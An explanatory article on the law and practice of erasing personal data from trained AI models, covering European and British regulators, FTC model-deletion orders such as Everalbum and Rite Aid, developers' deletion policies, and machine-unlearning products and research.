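Some developers argue that Article 11 of the GDPR relieves them of the duty to act on requests because they can't identify anyone in their training data. In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), the ICO accepted that this article might be relevant, but only if the developer can show that it can't identify people. The developer must also let people supply more information. For example, a man who wants his letter removed could supply the letter, and the developer could then search its dataset for it.

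The case for retraining is strongest when a developer used personal data unlawfully and the model can still reproduce them. It is much weaker when the training was lawful and nobody can extract the data, because the model may then be anonymous under the EDPB's test. An anonymous model can still retain a record's influence, so European law may let a developer keep what computer scientists would want unlearning to remove.

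### What complaints and court cases have tested

Regulators' early interventions left open what the law requires of a trained model. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. One condition for lifting the ban was a tool that let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI restored the service in April after adding a request form and other measures, but it didn't have to retrain its model.

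In 2024 the campaign group noyb complained to Austria's regulator about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date but could block answers to questions that mentioned the man's name, which would also block other information about him. A filter can therefore be a poor remedy for someone who wants a chatbot to give correct information about them.

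Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court in August 2024 to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August, and made that commitment permanent in September. The regulator then ended the case, so the court never ruled on what should happen to any model already trained on the posts.

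Two years later, Heaton (2026) reported in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts it is still unresolved how a person can have their details removed from a model already trained on them.

### Ten developers make commitments in Britain

That admission came with an announcement on 8 October 2026 that ten AI developers had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO had chosen 11 companies for supervision based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of riskier training data. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok.

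The ICO expects developers to have a lawful basis for training on personal data, explain what they do, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk, according to Poireault's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (2026). The companies' commitments include better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO says it is monitoring their progress.

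Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* describes modest changes. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes personal data at different stages of model development. Apple said it would add details about its safety measures and the filters that exclude some data from training. Such disclosures help people decide whether to object, but they don't remove the influence of anyone's data from an existing model.

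The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with British data protection law, and said it was raising this with the government. This could lead to better technology or to a law that requires less of developers. The regulator can already intervene before training, when it is easier to keep data out. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) reports that its work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta led to changes, including a pause in some processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations.

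More detailed rules are coming. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) said its plans for the following year included a code of practice on AI. Poireault reports that the code will be statutory and will also cover automated decisions.

### Ireland intervenes before launch

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead authority across the EU. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how it supervised AI products between 2021 and 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, and the regulator tries to influence a product's design before the company starts processing people's data. This supervision is separate from formal inquiries, and the report says it increased greatly as generative AI developed.

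The report has a section on the right to object, but none specifically on erasure. That emphasis makes practical sense, since leaving someone's posts out of training is much easier than making a trained model unlearn them. But early supervision does little for people who didn't know a company was using their data.

### What the EDPB found about erasure requests

The EDPB's coordinated investigation of erasure, adopted in February 2026, covered organisations of all kinds. Most of the 764 that responded had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% had received fewer than ten a year. At that rate, an organisation could save up requests and retrain a small model once or twice a year, although the one-month deadline would be a problem. The figures are less informative about big AI developers, since 431 of the respondents were public bodies.

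Organisations tended to reject either very few requests or more than half of them. Regulators that carried out formal enforcement found the rejections justified overall. But more than a dozen regulators reported difficulties with the exceptions, and some organisations applied them without considering the individual case. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it rejected every request about its models by citing the exceptions for research or free expression.

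Many organisations anonymise data instead of deleting it, and some do it badly. The EDPB found cases where an organisation had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. A developer that declares its model anonymous makes a similar claim that is harder to check. In February 2026 the EDPB was preparing guidelines on anonymisation that would take *EDPS v SRB* into account.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

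The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The proposal doesn't rewrite the grounds for erasure in Article 17, but it would affect erasure from models in three ways.

The first change would narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if someone else does. The Commission said this would put the court's recent case law into the legislation. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed it in February 2026, arguing that it went further than the court had. If the change became law, a company that received a model from someone else could more easily argue that erasure requests don't apply to it.

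Another provision would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, but would give people an unconditional right to object, which developers could no longer override by citing compelling grounds. This would strengthen the present right for people who object before a model is trained, but would still leave open what the developer has to do about a model that has already been trained.

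The proposal would also require developers to remove any sensitive data, such as health information, that they find in a dataset or model despite their efforts to keep it out. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching other people. This would expressly allow suppression in place of removal, at least for sensitive data. Because retraining is expensive, developers of large models would probably choose suppression nearly every time.

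Jameson, a lawyer at the firm Bird & Bird, wrote in October 2026 that none of the GDPR's existing conditions for using sensitive data applies neatly to developing a model. A special rule would remove that uncertainty. Under that rule, however, a patient whose diagnosis ended up in a model would depend on a filter, and she could not insist on retraining merely because the filter might fail.

### American orders to destroy models

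When a company obtains data unlawfully, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can take the more drastic step of seeking an order to destroy models built with the data. This remedy is known as a model deletion order or algorithmic disgorgement. In an early example from 2019, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from the data. The company had already collapsed, so the order had little effect on it.

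The 2021 order against Everalbum affected a working business, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched the feature on. But the feature was on by default for most users until April 2019, and they couldn't switch it off. Users in a few places, including Illinois, had a choice from 2018.

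Between 2017 and 2019, Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photographs with pictures from public datasets. It used the combined images to develop face recognition software that it sold to other businesses under the name Paravision. The FTC also alleged that the company had promised to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts but kept them.

Everalbum agreed to delete three things:

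- the photographs and videos of people who had closed their accounts;
- face templates made without users' express consent;
- any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

The last phrase makes the order very broad. The company would have to destroy a model trained on a million faces even if only one came from an Ever user. The FTC wouldn't have to show how much that face had influenced the parameters, which would be extremely difficult.

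Everalbum had to send the FTC a sworn statement that it had complied. Lying in it would be a crime, so the company's managers had a strong reason to tell the truth. But the statement is only the company's account of what it did, so an outsider can't use it to check for a forgotten copy on an engineer's computer. The public also can't test whether a later model was derived from an old one.

Everalbum's business survived. It had already closed the Ever app in August 2020, and in September it released a new face recognition model under the Paravision name and said the model used no Ever users' data. If so, the company had trained a replacement without the disputed records, as computer scientists recommend. It could still benefit from what its engineers had learned building the old models, and from any customers those models had attracted.

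The order's wording might also cover a new model trained on the old one's outputs, since its developers would have used the biometric data indirectly. But a regulator would need detailed training records to discover this. The order was directed at Everalbum, so a customer that had installed an older model on its own servers was not a party to it.

### From a children's diet app to a pharmacy chain

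In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The US government alleged that the company had collected information such as children's weight and food intake without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and had kept it indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data it had collected unlawfully, along with any models or algorithms derived from that data.

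The public announcement didn't identify a model, so outsiders couldn't tell how much WW lost by complying with the order. Destroying the results would have been easy if the company had used the data only for simple statistics, but it could have lost much more if it had trained a system to recommend diets to all its customers.

The case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, was about its use of face recognition. From 2012 to 2020, systems in hundreds of its stores compared customers' faces with pictures of people the chain suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Many of the pictures were of poor quality, and the systems produced thousands of false matches. As a result, staff followed and searched customers who had done nothing wrong, or accused them in front of others.

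In a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security in its stores for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected for the system and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The last requirement matters because Rite Aid had bought its technology from outside suppliers.

Even so, that requirement would not cover a supplier's model trained only on other people's faces, and the supplier could sell the same software to another shop. The five-year ban probably protected Rite Aid's customers more than destroying any algorithm.

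The FTC hasn't required companies to destroy models in every case. In 2023 it required Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete models derived from videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully. In a case about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, the government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings too long and used them to improve its speech recognition. Amazon paid $25 million, had to delete certain recordings, and could not use them for training in future. The announced terms didn't require it to destroy its existing speech recognition models.

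In January 2025 the FTC completed a settlement that applied the same remedy to location data. Gravy Analytics, a company that sold information about people's movements, had to delete its historical location data and products developed from it. Such products might include lists of people who visited certain places, so the remedy can apply to things much simpler than a neural network.

Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so no court had to decide how far the FTC can go in ordering a company to destroy a model. A developer that stood to lose a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have much more reason to fight such an order.

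### Deterrence and disproportion

The main argument for these orders is that a company shouldn't keep what it gained by breaking the law. Everalbum paid no fine, and an order to delete only the photographs would have let it keep the software it built with them. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the broader order because the agency had previously let companies such as Facebook and Google keep algorithms that benefited from improperly obtained data.

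Suppose a company can build a model worth $10 million by using data without permission, and has a 20% chance of being caught. A fine of $1.5 million would cost it $0.3 million on average. If it also had to delete the model, the average cost would rise to $2.3 million. That is a much stronger deterrent, but the company would still expect to profit from breaking the law. It would also keep whatever it earned before the deletion order, which can take years to arrive. More than three years passed between the start of Everalbum's training and its settlement.

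The argument against destroying a model is that the loss may bear little relation to the wrong. If a hospital unlawfully used 100 patients' records in a model trained on a million, destroying the model would also discard what it learned from the other 999,900. Doctors and patients who relied on it would suffer too. The penalty would also be larger for an expensive model than for a cheap one, even if both developers had misused the same 100 records.

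An order to destroy a model also leaves any downloaded copies in use. A duty to notify third parties, like Rite Aid's, might help if the developer knew who had those copies. If strangers had downloaded the model from a public website, the developer wouldn't know whom to notify.

European regulators have more graduated powers. Opinion 28/2024 says they can fine a developer, restrict its processing or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If erasing only part of the dataset isn't possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, but the order must be proportionate. In judging proportionality, they can consider whether the developer could correct the problem by retraining.

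A regulator could, for example, give the hospital six months to replace its model with one trained without the 100 records, and ban it from selling the old model in the meantime. The hospital would pay for the retraining, patients would keep the service, and the 100 people would have a date by which their records should stop influencing the model. If the hospital had deliberately used the records after patients refused, the regulator could add a fine large enough to remove the profit.

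## What do developers promise about deletion, and can they keep it?

Few people who want their data back will benefit from a regulator's order. Most will press a delete button or fill in a form, and what happens next depends on the developer's policy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta offer ways to delete stored data or object to a chatbot's answers, but none offers to remove a record's influence from a model already trained on it.

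### What happens to a deleted chat

OpenAI promises in its *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May, to remove a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. It makes exceptions for security and legal duties, and for chats already "de-identified and disassociated" from the account of a user who allowed training. The policy doesn't cover what deletion means for a model that has trained on the chat.

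The legal exception mattered in 2025, when the court in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI told users they could still control whether it trained on their chats, but for a time it couldn't keep its usual promise to delete them.

Anthropic's undated help page, *How long do you store my data?*, also lists exceptions to its 30-day limit. The company may keep a chat for two years if its safety systems flag it, and for up to five years in de-identified form if the user allowed training. Anthropic promises to leave deleted chats out of future training, but is unusually direct in warning that the data will remain "in models that have been trained" and in training runs already in progress.

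Suppose a woman deletes a chat on 1 June, two weeks after Anthropic began training a model on it. If the company releases that model in September, the model will have learned from the chat she deleted. This would be consistent with what Anthropic told her, although she might well have considered a September release a "future" model.

Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (27 March 2026), Google automatically deletes chats with its Gemini chatbot after 18 months by default. Users can delete them sooner, but if a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years. Google doesn't say in the notice what happens to models already trained on a deleted chat. The legal guide website Terms.Law warns that deletion doesn't remove the data from those models. That is almost certainly right, and Google should tell users so itself.

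Detaching a chat from a user's account protects her if the chat leaks, but it can also stop the company from finding the chat when she deletes it. Google gives this as its reason for keeping reviewed chats. Anthropic doesn't explain how it would find a de-identified chat to exclude it from future training. A detached chat may still identify the user, for instance if she mentioned being the only vet in a particular village.

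### People who never opened an account

Developers also train on web pages, which contain data about people who have never used a chatbot. Anthropic says it doesn't link personal data in these pages to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find what it holds about any one person.

Meta's request form is blunter, according to Saltman's guide *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, published by a company that makes software for deleting old posts. Meta says on the form that it doesn't let people "access, download, correct or delete" personal information from third parties that it may use for AI. The only box people can tick is for reporting a concern about personal information in an AI's response. Social Media Today reported that an earlier form did offer to "delete any personal information from third parties", so the newer one offers people less, though its wording is clearer.

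If a woman gives a developer the address of a web page about her, the developer could search for that page and leave it out of the next training run, even if her name is too common for it to find every mention of her in trillions of tokens. The ICO already expects something close to this from developers who say they can't identify people in their data.

### Blocking an answer

People can ask OpenAI to stop information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, according to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. They must send proof of identity, links to chats in which the information appeared, and reasons for removing it. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against factors such as freedom of expression and their role in public life. Anthropic asks for similar evidence, and Google accepts objections and requests for corrections.

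People can report only the answers they know about. If a chatbot gives a man's address to his former partner, he may never find out.

The table sorts the companies' promises by the five meanings of deletion.

| Meaning | What companies promise | Can the person check? |
|---|---|---|
| No further use | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let users keep their future chats out of training, with some exceptions for feedback | Hardly ever |
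| Deleting the stored record | OpenAI and Anthropic allow 30 days, with exceptions; Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years | Only that the chat has left their account |
| Copies held by others | No recall; OpenAI tells people to contact websites and search engines themselves | Yes, for public pages |
| Influence on trained models | Anthropic says it remains; OpenAI's policy and Google's notice don't say | No |
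| Outputs | All four accept requests or complaints | Partly, by asking the chatbot again |

Some of the wording could mislead people. OpenAI notes that people sometimes call a request to block answers an "erasure" request, so someone whose request succeeds could reasonably think that OpenAI has erased the data from the model. OpenAI also says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data, and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain ideas without memorising the original text.

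The parameters contain no folder of documents, but a Munich court found memorised song lyrics in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's milder statement that models "do not store text like a database" is accurate, but researchers extracted nearly all of *1984* from one of its models. A reader worried about a private letter could easily take either statement to mean that a model can't repeat it.

### Companies that sell unlearning

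Hirundo, an Israeli start-up, advertises "deep removal" of data from AI models, which the big developers don't offer. In *Machine Unlearning/Making AI Forget*, its chief executive, Luria (2025), told the World Intellectual Property Organization that Hirundo's product does this at a fraction of the cost of retraining. The outline of his talk contains no test results.

In March 2026 Hirundo announced results for several open models and said its software permanently removes personal data, among other things. The tests measured something else. Successful prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in a text trick a model, fell by 90.8% in one model and 60% in another. Measured bias fell by 43% and 53% in two models. (The headline promises a reduction in bias of up to 95%, but none of the listed results comes close.)

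To test the claim about personal data, Hirundo would have to train a model on known records, remove some of those records from the model, and compare the result with a model trained without them. A model can get much better at ignoring hidden instructions without losing anything it learned about a person.

Hirundo has also released the parameters of an "unlearned" version of Google's Gemma 4, though without a technical paper, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Outsiders can now test it with their own attacks. But Hirundo advertises the model as resistant to prompt injection, so even if it withstood those attacks, that wouldn't show that the company can delete someone's record.

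An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) asked who would decide what a model should unlearn, and whether developers would let an outside company make the changes. Even if developers refused, Hirundo's customers could still edit their own copies of open models. A bank might remove a man's data from its copy of Llama, but Meta's original and everyone else's copies would stay the same.

### Taking a song back out

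These claims matter commercially in music, where AI companies tell hesitant musicians that their music can always be removed later, according to *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026). *Human Made, Human Paid*, a post on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, compares removing music from a model to taking the eggs out of a baked cake. Chris Castle, who runs a website that tracks research on the subject, told Houghton that a contractual promise to leave songs out of future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them.

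In Global News' *The scramble is on to help unscramble the mess that is AI-generated*, Luria argues that the industry is stuck between shutting models down until developers retrain them, which he thinks is impractical, and leaving violations unresolved. Unlearning would be a valuable middle path if it worked, but the published evidence on music is discouraging.

In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first test of unlearning on a model that generates music from written descriptions. They tried to make a small version of Meta's MusicGen forget about 500 tracks from its training data. They used gradient ascent and, separately, trained the model to link the tracks' descriptions to random music.

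They then scored how far the model's music was from real recordings, with a higher score meaning less natural sound. A successful method would raise the score for the forgotten tracks and leave the score for other music unchanged.

| | Forgotten tracks | Other music |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3.33 | 4.91 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.87 | 9.46 |
| Random music | 3.88 | 9.93 |

The score rose by about 16% for the tracks the model was supposed to forget, but roughly doubled for other music. After gradient ascent, the model followed those tracks' descriptions slightly better than before. The other music came from a collection that MusicGen had never trained on, which may have made it more fragile. The experiment tested only two simple methods, so it doesn't rule out better ones, but a musician signing a contract now has little reason to rely on them.

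Kim and colleagues also point out that someone has to decide what the model should forget. A guitarist might want it to forget a particular melody, a recognisable style of playing, or everything it learned from the recording, and each requires a different test.

Some musicians may care more about being paid than about having their songs removed from a model. Complete Music Update (2026) describes research by Sony that uses unlearning to estimate which training songs influenced a piece of AI-generated music. This could help divide royalties, and it doesn't require the model to forget a song completely. The article also warns that press coverage went well beyond what the research showed.

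Suno, a leading AI music company, chose the more reliable option of replacing its models. On 9 September 2026 it launched v6 and said it would retire all its earlier models the same day. It told Music Business Worldwide (*Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG*, 2026) that it had trained v6 "entirely from scratch", without data from Universal or Sony, which are suing it over the earlier models.

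If that is true, Suno has done roughly what retraining from scratch requires, though outsiders can't inspect the training data. Some indirect influence may remain because Suno also trained v6 on users' choices between pairs of generated songs, and it presumably collected many of those choices while the old models were running. The choices probably contain very little information about any one recording, but they helped Suno build a better product.

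Suno replaced its models while facing lawsuits from some of the world's largest music companies, and an individual musician is unlikely to get the same response. Warner chose which of its music to provide for v6, so a musician who wants to withdraw may have to persuade the label as well as Suno.

### Are modest promises good enough?

A developer that promises only to block certain answers and leave data out of the next model may still protect people well. If a chatbot falsely says a man has a criminal record, a filter could block the claim the same day, while retraining could take months and the new model might repeat the mistake. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* also argues that unlearning can be useful without a formal guarantee.

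Leaving data out of the next model can also work quickly. Suppose training takes three months and each model then stays in service for six. If a user deletes a chat just after training starts, the developer will retire the model trained on it nine months later, at almost no extra cost. Retraining a large model every month to handle new deletion requests would cost far more.

A promise to keep a chat out of "future models" depends on each new model being built independently of the old one. If the developer builds the next model from the old one's parameters, or trains it on the old one's outputs, some of the chat's influence could carry over. OpenAI says it increasingly uses its own models to generate training material. The promise would therefore mean more if the developer also said whether future models will use the parameters or outputs of current ones.

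The best argument against modest promises is that people may get used to companies not honoring their right to erasure. If a company answers erasure requests by blocking outputs instead of removing the data, most people will never find out and so won't complain. Regulators may then conclude that people are satisfied, and lawmakers may write the weaker remedy into law, as the EU's Digital Omnibus would partly do for sensitive data. Developers would also have less reason to build systems that let them remove data.

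Accurate wording answers only part of this objection. Anthropic's users can learn that deletion won't change existing models, but that doesn't help someone who has already changed their mind. The warning is most useful before a person allows training, so it belongs next to the switch rather than on a separate help page. People whose data came from the web never see a switch. If the law entitles them to erasure from the model, a developer doesn't meet that obligation by saying it can't do it.

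### What a standard disclosure could include

California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI says in its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that the data may include personal information, and that users can opt out of training or ask the company to remove some information from responses. Meta answers similar questions about its training data. But the law doesn't require developers to explain what happens to a trained model when someone deletes their data.

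The word "unlearning" alone wouldn't fill that gap. The broad definition in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Event Report FPF July 2025 Roundtable* (2025) covers changes to any part of an AI system, including its filters. The privacy scholar Jevan Hutson similarly told the UW School of Law that unlearning covers techniques that "remove or suppress" data. A company could therefore truthfully say it had unlearned a woman's data when it had only added her name to a blocklist.

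The Trichordist suggests that musicians ask more precise questions before licensing their work, such as whether the company will keep the recordings in a separate training set, whether anyone has independently tested its unlearning process, how it will prove removal, what happens if removal fails, and who pays. Most of these questions would work equally well for medical notes. The one about payment is especially useful because a company that has agreed to pay for retraining has a reason to keep the cost down.

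A disclosure for chatbot users could be just as specific. A company could write, "We will delete this chat within 30 days and leave it out of training runs that start after today. Our current model has already trained on it, and we expect to retire that model by March." The company would need good records to make this promise, and users could at least check whether the company retired the model on time.

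*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation (2025)* finds that unlearning often falls short of what regulation would require, and calls on researchers and legislators to close the gaps together. Until they do, regulators may have to judge whether a developer has made a reasonable effort. Since *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* distinguishes removing data from suppressing outputs, it makes sense to judge these efforts separately. A regulator could assess suppression by asking how often reworded questions get past the filter. To assess removal, it could ask which models were trained on the data, when the developer will retire them, and whether their replacements will be trained from scratch.
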